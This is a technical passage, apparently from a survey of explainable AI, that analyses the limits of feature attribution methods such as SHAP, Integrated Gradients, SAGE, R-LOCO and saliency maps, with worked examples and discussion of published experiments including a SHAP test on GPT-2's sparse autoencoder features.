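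For a model with one feature and a single baseline, completeness fixes the score at $f(x) - f(x')$, so the score depends only on the outputs at the input and the baseline. The fertiliser model $4x - x^2$ and the model $x^2/3$ both output 3 at $x = 3$ and 0 at the baseline of zero, so every complete method gives $x$ a score of 3 in both. But their slopes at $x = 3$ are −2 and +2, so someone who sees only the score can't tell whether a small increase in $x$ would raise or lower the output.

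The general proof constructs such pairs for any behaviour near the input and any score $\phi$. It keeps the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and adds a straight line outside it, whose slope makes the output at the baseline equal $f(x) - \phi$. For example, suppose a model has a slope of −2 between 2.5 and 3.5 and outputs 3 at $x = 3$, so it outputs 4 at 2.5. The score is 3 if the line from there reaches 0 at the baseline and −5 if it reaches 8, although the model behaves the same near the input in both cases.

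This construction requires two assumptions:

- The feature has a continuous range around the input, and part of the baseline data lies outside the neighbourhood.
- The possible models include those that follow the chosen behaviour inside the neighbourhood and straight lines outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition for piecewise linear behaviour.

If a user sees the score and answers "lower the feature" with probability $p$, the answer is right with probability $p$ for the first model of a pair and $1 - p$ for the second. Guessing at random without looking at the model does equally well. Bilodeau and colleagues judge a rule by its worst performance over all the models in each group, so one such pair proves that no rule can guarantee better results than guessing. The theorem doesn't imply that every rule does this badly on the models people train in practice.

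They also prove a result about averages, using models too simple for the main theorem. One family is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input is 1. If the baseline data have a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.6, the score is $0.4a - 1$ and the slope is $2a - 1$. The two have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens 30 per cent of the time. Always guessing that the slope is negative would be wrong 31 per cent of the time, so the sign of the score is almost useless here. But knowledge about the model can make the score useful, because a user who knew the family could compare the score with −0.8 instead of 0 and always get the sign of the slope right.

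### Limits of the gradient

Bilodeau and colleagues contrast these methods with the gradient, which they say perfectly detects whether a model responds to a feature if the changes are small enough. How small the changes must be depends on the model. The functions $0$ and $c(x-3)^2$ both have a slope of zero at $x = 3$, but however narrow the neighbourhood around that point, a large enough $c$ makes the second function change substantially within it. No single width therefore works for all differentiable models, so the claim needs a limit on curvature.

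Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a similar conclusion by a different method. They start with all the models that agree with a known prediction, then keep only those that also share its explanation. They count the explanation as informative if the remaining set is less complex, as measured by how well its functions can fit random noise. By this standard, gradients are uninformative when the model could be any differentiable function, and SHAP values are uninformative when it could be any decision tree. Gradients become informative if the slopes and curvature are small, and SHAP values if the trees are shallow.

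Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of single predictions provide no "tangible information" about complex models. This is too strong in general, because a gradient rules out every model with a different slope at that input. Their result shows that ruling out those models doesn't reduce the complexity of the remaining set. They suggest that developers could make explanations informative by disclosing limits on the model's complexity, or by confirming that an explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

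### Experiments on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether their results carry over to trained networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit, chess, protein location and the age of shellfish) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). They trained ten networks per dataset and explained each network's outputs on 20 test examples. To find the correct answers, they moved one feature at a time to 20 evenly spaced values, up to 10 per cent of its range in either direction, and recorded the outputs.

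| Data | Average test accuracy of the networks |
|---|---|
| Wine, credit, chess, protein location | 100%, 80%, 99%, 85% |
| MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 | 99%, 90%, 80% |

The shellfish networks predict a number instead of a class and had a mean squared error of 4.5.

For recourse, the correct answer depended on whether the average output was higher after raising the feature than after lowering it. For spurious features, it depended on whether the output varied more than it did for 80 per cent of a comparison sample. Bilodeau and colleagues tried 40 thresholds on each method's scores and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. They report these curves but don't summarise them in a table of scores.

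SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every case. On tabular data, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though not reliably. On images, all the methods performed about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that the tabular networks were simpler, so their gradients remained accurate over larger changes. They found similar results with changes between 1 and 50 per cent of the range.

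Part of the failure on recourse probably comes from the rule used to interpret the scores, which predicted that raising a feature would help if its score exceeded a threshold. This rule can fail even on a linear model. For $f(x) = x$ with a baseline of zero, an input of −1 has a contribution of −1, yet raising $x$ raises the output. Dividing the score by the input minus the baseline corrects the sign. The sign problem may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its mean, since an input is rarely below the minimum. The division could also improve results on nearly linear networks, but the theorem still applies. In the fertiliser example, the division gives +1, while the slope is −2.

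### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs that answer it. The farmer needs only two extra runs to learn that 3.1 bags would give a smaller harvest than 3 bags, and that 2 bags would give a larger one.

Checking whether a model responds to a feature anywhere in a range takes more runs. The user tries $n$ random values and reports a response if the output rises for any of them. Suppose the output can change by at most $L$ per unit of the feature, the range has width $\delta$, and the user wants to detect a rise of at least $\varepsilon$. If the rise peaks well inside the range, it covers a width of at least $2\varepsilon/L$, so the chance of finding it is at least

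$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

With $L = 1$, $\delta = 0.05$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, five runs detect the rise 92 per cent of the time, and the test never gives a false positive.

The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can act together. For ten features, such as ten pixels of a watermark, the fraction in the brackets becomes $0.4^{10}$, or about 0.0001. A 90 per cent chance of detection then takes about 22,000 runs, close to Bilodeau and colleagues' estimate of roughly 20,000. For 20 features it takes about 210 million. These figures could also be too low, because a rise that peaks at the edge of the range may cover only half the width. If that happens for all ten features, detection takes about 22 million runs.

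Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no search of this kind can avoid exponential growth in the worst case. The guarantee also requires a known limit $L$, which users rarely have for a trained network. Without one, there could be a narrow spike between the tested values. Direct querying is therefore practical for specific changes to one or a few features, but searching over many features at once requires further assumptions about the model.

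### How far the theorems reach

The impossibility theorems don't apply to linear models, because their slopes are the same near the input and on the way to the baseline. Limiting a model's curvature also helps. If the second derivative of a one-feature model never exceeds $M$ in size, the slope at the input differs from the average slope to the baseline by at most $M$ times half the distance between the input and the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues note that limiting only steepness doesn't help, since the constructed pairs can have gentle slopes.

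The fertiliser model has $M = 2$ and a distance of 3, so the average slope and the slope at the input can differ by up to 3. They differ by the full 3 here, since the average is +1 and the slope at the input is −2. With a baseline of 2.8, the contribution is −0.36 over a distance of 0.2, which gives an average slope of −1.8. The slope at the input must then be between −2.0 and −1.6, so the contribution has the same sign as that slope. A nearby baseline therefore makes the contribution a good estimate of sensitivity, but the contribution no longer measures the effect of removing the feature.

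It is less clear how often trained networks behave like the constructed pairs. In *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability*, Li, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) took networks trained on small regression datasets and fitted a linear function around each of many inputs. They then measured how well each function predicted the network's output on nearby data. The errors generally grew as the neighbourhoods widened, but at moderate widths the functions fitted well and still differed between inputs. Some of the networks had been trained with a penalty that encouraged good linear fits, which makes them easier to fit than usual.

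This is evidence that such networks are fairly smooth around their inputs, which favours the gradient and LIME. It doesn't show that contributions indicate the effects of small changes, because the constructed pairs can also be straight near the input and bend only on the way to the baseline. A more relevant comparison is between the slope at the input and the average slope to the baseline. Ancona and colleagues found that the two nearly coincide on a shallow network that classified film reviews. All their methods agreed on this network, and the summed scores of almost any number of words matched the effect of removing those words. A user can check a single prediction by dividing each Integrated Gradients score by the feature's distance from the baseline and comparing the result with the gradient.

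Contributions still show how a model's output came to differ from its output at the baseline, as they were designed to do. The farmer's three bags did add 3 to the harvest. On additive models, a feature's contribution is also the amount the output would fall if that feature alone returned to its baseline value.

Bilodeau and colleagues mention a study of cancer trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. A criterion either applies or doesn't, so the theorem about continuous features does not strictly cover this case. The inference is still unsafe, because a criterion's positive and negative effects can average out to zero, as they do for XOR. Dropping the criterion and recalculating the survival estimate would show its effect with the other criteria in place.

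## From single predictions to the whole model

A bank that wants to know which features its credit model relies on needs one score per feature across all applicants. The most direct way to get it is to average the feature's scores for single predictions over a dataset. This is hardly necessary for a linear model, because one coefficient describes a feature's effect on every input. In a model with interactions, a feature can raise the output for half of the inputs and lower it for the rest, so the result depends on how the analyst combines the scores.

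### Signed and absolute averages

Take $f = x_1x_2$, where the two features are independent and each is 1 or −1 with equal probability. If absent features are averaged over the data, knowing one feature leaves the expected output at zero, because the other is as likely to be −1 as 1. Only both together determine the output, so the Shapley value splits it equally:

$$\phi_1 = \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}x_1x_2$$

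Each feature's score is therefore ½ on half of the inputs and −½ on the other half. The signed average is zero and the average absolute score is ½.

The signed average would also be zero for the linear model $f = x_1 + x_2$, where the score of $x_1$ is $x_1$. Shapley values measured from the average output describe departures from that average, which cancel over the data that define it. With independent features, this happens in every model, linear or not. With a fixed baseline, the signed average of a linear feature is $w_i(\mu_i - x_i')$, which shows how far the data lie from the baseline on average, not how much the model relies on the feature. Signed averages are more useful for comparing groups, such as younger and older applicants, because the scores need not cancel within a group.

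Averaging absolute scores prevents positive and negative scores from cancelling, but loses the direction of the feature's effect. In a linear model, the average absolute score also depends on the data. It equals $|w_i|$ times the feature's average distance from its mean, so a feature with a large weight gets a low score if it rarely varies.

### Partial dependence, permutation and SAGE

A partial dependence plot shows the model's average output as one feature changes. For each value $a$, the analyst sets feature $i$ to $a$ in all $n$ rows of the data, leaves the other features alone and averages the outputs:

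$$\mathrm{PD}_i(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} f(x^{(k)}_{i \to a})$$

For a linear model, the plot is a straight line with slope $w_i$. For $x_1x_2$, the plots for both features are flat at zero because the other feature averages to zero, so someone who saw only these plots would conclude that the model ignores its inputs. Individual conditional expectation curves show one line per row instead of the average. Half of the lines for $x_1$ rise and half fall, which reveals the interaction.

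Permutation importance measures a feature's effect on the model's accuracy rather than on its output. The analyst shuffles one column, runs the model on the altered rows and records how much the error rises. In the product example, shuffling $x_1$ changes its value in half of the rows. In those rows the output flips between 1 and −1, which gives a squared error of 4, so the average squared error rises by 2.

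SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, divides the model's accuracy among the features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a set of features as the reduction in error that they bring:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_\emptyset, Y)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f_S(X_S), Y)\bigr]$$

Here $Y$ is the target, $\ell$ is a measure of error such as squared error, $f_S$ is the model's average output given the features in $S$, and $f_\emptyset$ is its average output with no features known. The SAGE scores are the Shapley values of this $v$. They equal the average of the Shapley values that explain the model's error on each row, but Covert and colleagues estimate them by sampling, without explaining every row first. They suggest ending the sampling when the largest standard error is a small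 fraction, such as 1 per cent, of the range of scores.

The table compares these summaries with the Shapley effect, which divides the variance of the model's output among the features. The features are independent, and each is either 1 or −1. In the last column, the target is $x_1$, but the model also adds $x_2$ to its output. In the other two columns, the target equals the output.

| Summary | Measures | $x_1$ in $x_1x_2$ | $x_1$ in $x_1 + x_2$ | $x_2$ in $x_1 + x_2$, target $x_1$ |
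|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed average Shapley value | output | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Absolute average Shapley value | output | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Slope of partial dependence | output | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley effect | output | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| Permutation importance | accuracy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| SAGE | accuracy | ½ | 1 | −1 |

Permutation importance can't distinguish the product from the sum, because shuffling either feature of the product destroys the whole joint effect. The two scores for the product add up to 4, although the error without any features is 1. SAGE divides the joint effect between the two features, so its scores add up to the total reduction in error.

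### Importance for the output and for accuracy

The last column of the table shows why an analyst should decide which kind of importance to measure. $x_2$ affects the output as much as $x_1$ does, but it makes the predictions worse. An applicant or auditor asking whether the model uses $x_2$ needs a score that measures its effect on the output, while a developer looking for a harmful or corrupted column needs one that measures the effect on accuracy. *GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) treats these as different kinds of explanation, and counts two methods as disagreeing only if they were meant to explain the same behaviour.

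SAGE and permutation importance also differ in that column, although both measure accuracy. Shuffling $x_2$ replaces one source of noise with another, so the error doesn't change. SAGE compares the model's error when it uses $x_2$ with its error when $x_2$ is averaged out, and averaging would remove the noise.

When features are correlated, their importance also depends on how the method removes a feature. Suppose $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$, and both the model and the target equal $x_1$. Permutation importance is 2 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. SAGE as originally defined, with absent features averaged conditionally, gives each ½. Retraining the model without each feature gives both zero, the same problem with redundant features that ROAR has. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticises SAGE for crediting unused features in this way and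 for giving most features some importance, which makes the list of important features unmanageably long. The sampling algorithm that Covert and colleagues use in practice draws absent features independently of those present, which gives 1 and 0 here.

None of these scores directly shows which features to keep. A developer who dropped every feature with a retraining score of zero would delete both copies and lose all the information. Sarpong and Commey treat feature selection as a separate decision that needs its own objective, and cite counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen in which choosing features by Shapley value gives a poor set.

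Scores for accuracy can still help recover relevant features. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024) tested this on artificial data with six relevant features and a model built from decision trees. They resampled the data 100 times and selected the top six features each time. With 200 examples of the rarer class per feature, SAGE and Shapley effects found the correct six most of the time, while average absolute SHAP values rarely did. With 100 such examples per feature, all three methods almost never found all six.

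Shapley effects succeeded even though they measure output rather than accuracy, so the result doesn't favour accuracy scores in general. The result is also limited to one process for generating the tree-model data, and the correct answer came from that process rather than from the trained models.

### Koenen and Wright's simulations

A method can describe single predictions well but rank features poorly. Koenen and Wright showed this in 2024 with simulations comparing four groups of methods.

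| Group | Methods | Recovering effects in single predictions | Separating relevant from irrelevant features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | gradient, SmoothGrad, saliency maps | failed | almost perfect on linear effects |
| Fixed reference | Input×Gradient, LRP | mostly good on linear effects, worse on nonlinear ones | poor on nonlinear effects |
| Chosen reference | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | good with the mean as baseline | clearly weaker than the Shapley-based group |
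| Shapley-based | DeepSHAP, expected gradients | good, with an advantage on weak effects | most reliable overall |

Expected gradients averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines drawn from the data, as DeepSHAP does with DeepLIFT.

To test explanations of single predictions, Koenen and Wright generated targets by adding up the separate effects of 12 features. They trained neural networks on this data and explained the predictions for 1,000 test rows. For each feature, they correlated its true effects with its attribution scores across the rows. They repeated the simulation 200 times with effects of different shapes and strengths.

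The gradient fails here because a linear feature's slope stays the same when its contribution changes. Because the correlation ignores constant shifts and changes of scale, two methods with different baselines can both score well even if they rank the features of a single row differently. Koenen and Wright conclude that most of the disagreement between contribution methods comes from their baselines.

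Standardizing the data can remove some of that disagreement. When the researchers subtracted each feature's mean and divided by its standard deviation, zero became a neutral baseline and most contribution methods agreed. Without this step, methods with an implicit baseline of zero were less accurate and less stable, especially on nonlinear effects. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT avoided the problem if the analyst set the baseline to the mean.

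The importance test used 20 features, ten of which affected the target. For each row, Koenen and Wright compared the ten features with the largest absolute scores to the ten relevant ones. In this test, the gradient did very well, even when the networks had little training data. DeepSHAP with the RevealCancel rule did better than the gradient on nonlinear effects when samples were large. Input×Gradient and LRP had serious difficulty with nonlinear effects.

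The gradient can fail one test and pass the other. Suppose a network should learn $x_1$ but learns $x_1 + 0.1x_2$. At the input (0.05, 1), $x_1$ contributes 0.05 and $x_2$ contributes 0.1, measured from a baseline of zero, so the irrelevant feature $x_2$ ranks first by contribution. The slopes are 1 and 0.1 everywhere, so the gradient correctly ranks $x_1$ first in every row.

In this example, if both features are standard normal, their average absolute contributions are 0.80 and 0.08, which is the correct order. The test doesn't measure this, because Koenen and Wright computed an F1 score for the ranking in each row and then averaged the scores. Averaging the attributions first, to get one ranking for the whole model, would have corrected many errors in single rows. Katakam's ROAR test used such whole-model rankings, and the methods nearly tied.

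The simulations therefore support using the gradient to detect which features a network responds to, but they are weaker evidence against contribution methods as summaries of the whole model. The simulations also include no correlated features or interactions, the two cases in which summaries differ most.

### Explanations for regions

Some models are simple within each part of the input space and complicated only as a whole. Amoukou and Brunel (2025), in *Regional Explanations*, use the example

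$$f(x) = \begin{cases} x_1 + x_2 & \text{if } x_6 \le 0 \\ x_3 + x_4 & \text{if } x_6 > 0 \end{cases}$$

with six independent features spread evenly between −1 and 1. When $x_6$ is negative, changing $x_3$ alone has no effect. Even so, the exact Shapley value of $x_3$ is $x_3/4$. In half of the orders of arrival, $x_3$ comes before $x_6$, when the calculation still averages over both formulas and $x_3$ counts for half its value.

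The features in use get $\tfrac{3}{4}x_1$ and $\tfrac{3}{4}x_2$, but an unused feature can still score higher. When $x_1 = x_2 = 0.2$, $x_3 = x_4 = 0.8$ and $x_6$ is negative, each feature in use scores 0.15 and each unused one scores 0.2. The switch $x_6$ gets −0.3, so the scores add up to the correct output of 0.4.

Amoukou and Brunel prove the general result for functions that are linear on separate boxes and report that LIME has the same problem. Its altered copies can fall on both sides of the switch, so its surrogate mixes the two formulas. On a model of German credit data, halving the width of LIME's neighbourhood also reversed the sign of 20 per cent of its coefficients.

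A feature that has zero weight everywhere and plays no part in choosing the formula has an exact Shapley value of zero when the features are independent. In the example, $x_3$ gets credit because the model uses it for other inputs. The theorem does not show that Shapley values credit features the model never uses, although the paper's abstract can be read that way.

Whether that credit is a mistake depends on what the output is compared with. The scores divide up the difference between the output and its average over all rows, and the model uses $x_3$ on half of those rows. Someone who wants to know which features matter when $x_6 \le 0$ can average absent features over only the rows that meet that condition. The Shapley values for the first four features then become 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. This requires knowing the regions.

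R-LOCO, the method that Amoukou and Brunel propose, tries to find them from the data. LOCO stands for "leave out covariates", where a covariate is a feature. The method works in four steps:

1. Train one model with all the features and one model without each feature.
2. For every row, record how much the error changes when each feature is missing.
3. Group rows in which the same features affect the error.
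4. Average the changes within each group and give the result to all its members.

In the example, rows with $x_6 \le 0$ have an average score of ⅓ for $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_6$, and zero for the rest. A new input gets the scores of the group nearest to it. R-LOCO therefore gives $x_1$ a score of ⅓ even when $x_1$ is zero and adds nothing to the output. Its scores measure how much each feature matters for accuracy within a region, not how much it contributes to one prediction.

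Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on three functions with switches. They left the switches out of the ranking and counted how many of the locally relevant features had top scores.

| Method | Linear pieces | Curved pieces | Pieces with interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97% | 86% | 67% |
| R-LOCO, given the true regions | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| LOCO for the whole model | 50% | 50% | 50% |
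| Exact Shapley values | 41% | 30% | 44% |
| LIME | 53% | 43% | 44% |

The 41 per cent reported for Shapley values is lower than the formulas imply. With scores of $\tfrac{3}{4}x_1$, $\tfrac{3}{4}x_2$, $\tfrac{1}{4}x_3$ and $\tfrac{1}{4}x_4$, and zero for $x_5$, the top two should contain about 80 per cent of the relevant features. The reported figure is close to the 40 per cent expected from choosing two of the five features at random. The theorem therefore explains only part of the reported gap, and the rest may come from the implementation or the evaluation. R-LOCO's result is still good evidence that it can find simple regions.

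The real-data tests of R-LOCO used tree models for diabetes and California house prices. The researchers set the highest- or lowest-ranked features to zero and measured the change in error. R-LOCO did best on the diabetes data. On the housing data, it did best for the top three features, but a competing regional method did slightly better further down the ranking. These tests favour methods that score features by their effect on accuracy, which R-LOCO estimates directly and ordinary SHAP values do not.

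R-LOCO fails on the product $x_1x_2$. When each feature is either 1 or −1, leaving out either one raises the squared error by 1 in every row, so the method can't separate the rows. Amoukou and Brunel discuss a close variant, $x_2$ times the sign of $x_1$, and suggest adding the signed change in output to the data used for grouping. This doesn't solve the problem, because the inputs (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same output and the same signed changes, although $x_2$ has opposite effects in them. The added data separate high outputs from low ones, but not the region where $x_1 = 1$ from the region where $x_1 = -1$.

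GRANITE, by Herbinger and colleagues, does handle the product. It splits the data repeatedly, as a decision tree does, and chooses splits that reduce the disagreement between two explanation methods. Splitting on $x_2$ leaves $f = x_1$ in one region and $f = -x_1$ in the other. One coefficient then describes $x_1$ throughout each region, and the partial dependence plots have slopes of 1 and −1 instead of being flat. But $x_2$ no longer varies within a region, so its score there is zero. An explanation that gives the scores without the split therefore hides the model's dependence on $x_2$.

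### A test inside GPT-2

Averaging can also lose information about a language model's internal features. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, compared SHAP scores for single sentences with averaged scores in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 124 million parameters. They used a network called a sparse autoencoder to rewrite one layer's activations as a combination of 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at once.

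The researchers trained two probes, small classifiers that predict from these features whether a film review is positive. The linear probe was right 76.1 per cent of the time. The nonlinear probe, a network with 32 hidden neurons, was right 73.5 per cent of the time. It used 116 features that were often active and had nonzero weights in the linear probe. The researchers used SHAP to explain the probes' outputs, then checked the explanations by intervening on GPT-2, either setting a feature to zero (ablation) or adding a fixed amount to it (steering). After each intervention, they measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

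The table gives average rank correlations between SHAP scores and the effects of ablation across 100 sentences. "Importance" compares sizes and "direction" compares signed values. For each sentence, the candidates were the 20 features with the largest scores in that sentence and the 20 with the largest averaged scores.

| Probe and candidates | Importance: single sentence | Importance: averaged | Direction: single sentence | Direction: averaged |
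|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all candidates | 0.414 | −0.269 | 0.135 | −0.158 |
| Linear, active only | 0.202 | 0.285 | 0.144 | −0.311 |
| Nonlinear, all candidates | 0.345 | −0.223 | 0.102 | −0.239 |
| Nonlinear, active only | 0.077 | 0.371 | 0.094 | −0.438 |

Scores for single sentences seem much better than averaged scores at identifying important features only when the candidates include inactive features. Many features with large averaged scores are inactive in a given sentence, and setting an inactive feature to zero changes nothing. When Xie and Al-Moubayed removed the inactive features, the remaining difference was not statistically significant with the linear probe, and the advantage reversed with the nonlinear probe (0.077 against 0.371). Single-sentence scores kept their advantage in direction with both probes, although the correlations were weak, at 0.09 to 0.14.

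Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging destroys information about direction. However, they averaged signed scores, so positive and negative values could cancel, as in the product example. With the linear probe, a feature's averaged score equals its weight times the difference between its mean in 2,000 test sentences and its mean in 100 background sentences. Both samples came from the same collection, so the difference is mostly chance, and the score's sign is little guide to the feature's effect. The score's size can still be informative, because features with large weights and variable activations tend to get the largest scores by chance.

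The distribution of activations may also explain why the correlations between the averaged scores and direction were negative instead of near zero. A feature that is usually inactive but occasionally very active is more likely to have a background mean far above its true mean than far below it. The largest averaged scores would then tend to have the opposite sign to the feature's weight.

The steering results support this interpretation. Across the 116 features, the linear probe's averaged SHAP scores correlated at −0.054 with the direction of the steering effect, while its weights correlated at 0.410. A single number per feature can therefore preserve direction if the analyst uses the feature's weight rather than the average of its signed SHAP scores.

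The averaged scores correlated somewhat with the size of the steering effects (0.256 for the linear probe and 0.279 for the nonlinear one). When the researchers repeated the test on ten random sets of 20 features, no result remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment came from. When they added a phrase such as "it was wonderful", single-sentence and averaged SHAP scores identified the features whose activation had changed equally well, with an AUC of 0.792. When they deleted the only sentiment word, both scores did little better than chance, with AUCs of 0.520 and 0.509 respectively. Deleting a word leaves no active feature to which SHAP can attribute the change, and they suggest that the word's effect is distributed in small amounts across many other features.

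The interventions in this study measured GPT-2's behaviour, not the probes', so weak correlations do not prove that SHAP describes the probes badly. A probe can rely on a feature that GPT-2 doesn't use to predict the next word. The ablation test also removed each feature at every position in the sentence, while the SHAP scores covered only the last position. Xie and Al-Moubayed tested one small model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task, and they leave open whether the results apply elsewhere.

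## Reasoning patterns in image and language models

Images and text raise problems for feature attribution that small tables don't. An image has thousands of features, and a single pixel means little on its own. A language model produces its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes an input for the next. Researchers have tested attribution methods in both settings on networks trained to follow a one-sentence rule, such as "answer 1 if the image contains a large box".

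### Rules about letters and boxes

*Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar, 2022) introduced SMERF, an early benchmark of this kind. Its images measure 64 by 64 pixels and show up to three white objects in random places on a black background: a letter (A or B), a large box of 10 by 10 pixels and a small box of 4 by 4. The researchers trained a network for each of seven rules for labelling the images.

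| Type | Rule for the label |
|---|---|
| Simple | 1 if the large box is present, otherwise 0 |
| Simple | 0 for the letter A, 1 for B |
| Complex | 1 if both boxes are present, otherwise 0 |
| Complex, conditional | with the small box, 1 if the large box is also present; without it, the letter decides |
| Complex, conditional | with the large box, 1 if the small box is also present; without it, the letter decides |
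| Complex, conditional | with the small box, the letter decides; without it, 1 if the large box is present |
| Complex, conditional | with the large box, the letter decides; without it, 1 if the small box is present |

The objects can appear in 12 combinations, and the training data included every combination for which the rule defines a label. Kim and colleagues tested each network on new images of each combination. Accuracy was at least 90 per cent on every combination and usually close to 100. Because many combinations differ by only one object, these results are stronger evidence of which objects change the network's answer than a high overall accuracy would be.

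The main score is the share of attribution that falls on the objects that decide the label, and a method succeeds if this share exceeds one half. On the simple rules, most methods succeeded on average, except the gradient, SmoothGrad, deconvolution and guided backpropagation. The last two are variants of the gradient that discard negative signals as they pass back through the network. Only DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule succeeded on every combination for both simple rules.

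On the complex rules, every method's average fell. Integrated Gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT barely reached one half, and DeepSHAP fell further. Only LRP with the $\epsilon$-rule succeeded on every combination for any complex rule, and it did so only for the rule in which the label depended on both boxes. Kim and colleagues found the same decline with two larger standard networks, AlexNet and VGG16. In the Integrated Gradients maps they show, nearly all the objects are highlighted under every rule, so a user could not tell which rule a network follows.

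The black background probably helped some methods. Black pixels have the value zero, so Input×Gradient and Integrated Gradients with a black baseline give them zero attribution whatever the network does. These methods can put attribution only on the white objects. If an image contains just one object, they score almost perfectly without distinguishing relevant from irrelevant objects. If it contains both boxes and only the large one matters, a map that copied the image would place about 86 per cent of its attribution on the large box, which covers 100 pixels against the small box's 16. The gradient lacks this advantage because it can also give attribution to black pixels where a white object would change the output.

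This explains why scores fell as the number of objects in the image grew, even under the simple rules, and why they also fell when Kim and colleagues replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums. With the photographs, every method's worst result was far below one half, even on the simple rules.

The ground truth for the conditional rules is also disputable. Under one rule, the letter determines the label only if the large box is absent. If an image contains the large box and a B, the label is 0 whatever the letter is, so the correct map highlights only the box. Thirteen of the 15 method variants had their worst result on such images, mostly because they highlighted the letter more.

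A contribution method measures from an image without either object, and the letter matters on the way there. The output is 0 with the box alone, 1 with the letter alone and 0 with both. The rule does not define the output for an empty image, so suppose that it is ½. Treating each object as one feature, the Shapley values are

$$\phi_{\text{letter}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(1 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + (0 - 0)\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \phi_{\text{box}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[(0 - \tfrac{1}{2}) + (0 - 1)\bigr] = -\tfrac{3}{4}.$$

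The letter gets a quarter of the absolute attribution, and the test counts any attribution to it as an error. But if the output on the empty image is between 0 and 1, the letter's share cannot exceed one half, so the choice of ground truth explains only part of the failure.

### Watermarks and brightness

If attribution maps mostly highlight whatever stands out in an image, they may seem to reveal a network's reasoning when they don't. Clark and colleagues tested for this in February 2026 with the watermarked cats and dogs described earlier. They trained one group of networks on images where the watermark was informative about the class, a second on images where it was equally common in both classes, and a third on images without watermarks. They then explained each network's output for the same test images with and without a watermark, using Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, deconvolution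 and Gradient SHAP (a sampled form of expected gradients).

In all three groups, pixels in the watermarked area received about twice the image's average attribution when the watermark was there, and about the average when it wasn't. The presence of the watermark explained between 45 and 67 per cent of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced during training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. An edge detector that never uses the network produced similar maps.

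A map that highlights a watermark is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on it as a shortcut. This applies to a well-known result in which researchers used LRP to find a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses and concluded that the classifier depended on it. The watermark was more common in one class, but LRP might have highlighted it anyway.

Clark and colleagues go further and call the attributions "largely independent of the actual model". The experiment doesn't establish this, because brightness enters the contribution formulas directly. If a linear model gives a pixel a weight of 0.5 and a watermark raises the pixel's value from 0.4 to 0.8, the contribution measured from black rises from 0.2 to 0.4, which is correct for a black baseline. If the colour scale is inverted, so that white is 0, the same watermark lowers the value from 0.6 to 0.2 and the contribution from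 0.3 to 0.1.

Clark and colleagues observed this kind of reversal. They retrained the networks on images with inverted values, which left the pictures unchanged and barely affected accuracy. Gradient SHAP and LRP with the $\epsilon$-rule then gave the area *less* attribution when it had a watermark, as did Integrated Gradients in two of the three groups. Deconvolution and the other version of LRP still gave it more. For the methods that reversed, the values' distance from zero seems to matter more than edges or visibility in general.

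The researchers also took absolute values before averaging, which hides one way the networks could differ. For example, if the watermark covers two pixels, their contributions might be 3 and −3 in a network that cancels it out, and 4 and −2 in a network that treats it as a sign of a dog. The absolute values add up to 6 in both networks, but the signed totals are 0 and 2.

Watermarks received more attribution in the networks trained without them than in any others, and this may be partly faithful to how those networks behaved. Their AUC was 0.90 on images without watermarks, 0.87 when half of each class had one, and 0.85 when most dogs but few cats had one. The watermark evidently disturbed their outputs and seems to have pushed them towards "cat", since a push towards "dog" would have raised the last figure.

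In a second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of photographs of animals and vehicles. They split each image into hue, lightness and saturation and measured how much of the attribution went to lightness. In one group, they darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. The AUC of networks trained on these images fell from 0.97 to 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the class, which shows that the networks relied heavily on lightness.

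A dark image is as informative as a bright one for these networks. Yet every method except deconvolution gave lightness more attribution in bright images than in dark ones, regardless of how the network was trained. This resembles the earlier stopped-heart example, where an informative value near zero receives little attribution because it is close to the baseline. Deconvolution, which does not multiply by the input, gave lightness more attribution in both dark and bright images, and only when lightness had been informative. A baseline of average lightness might help the other methods, but Clark and colleagues used default settings throughout. They also tested only one type of convolutional network.

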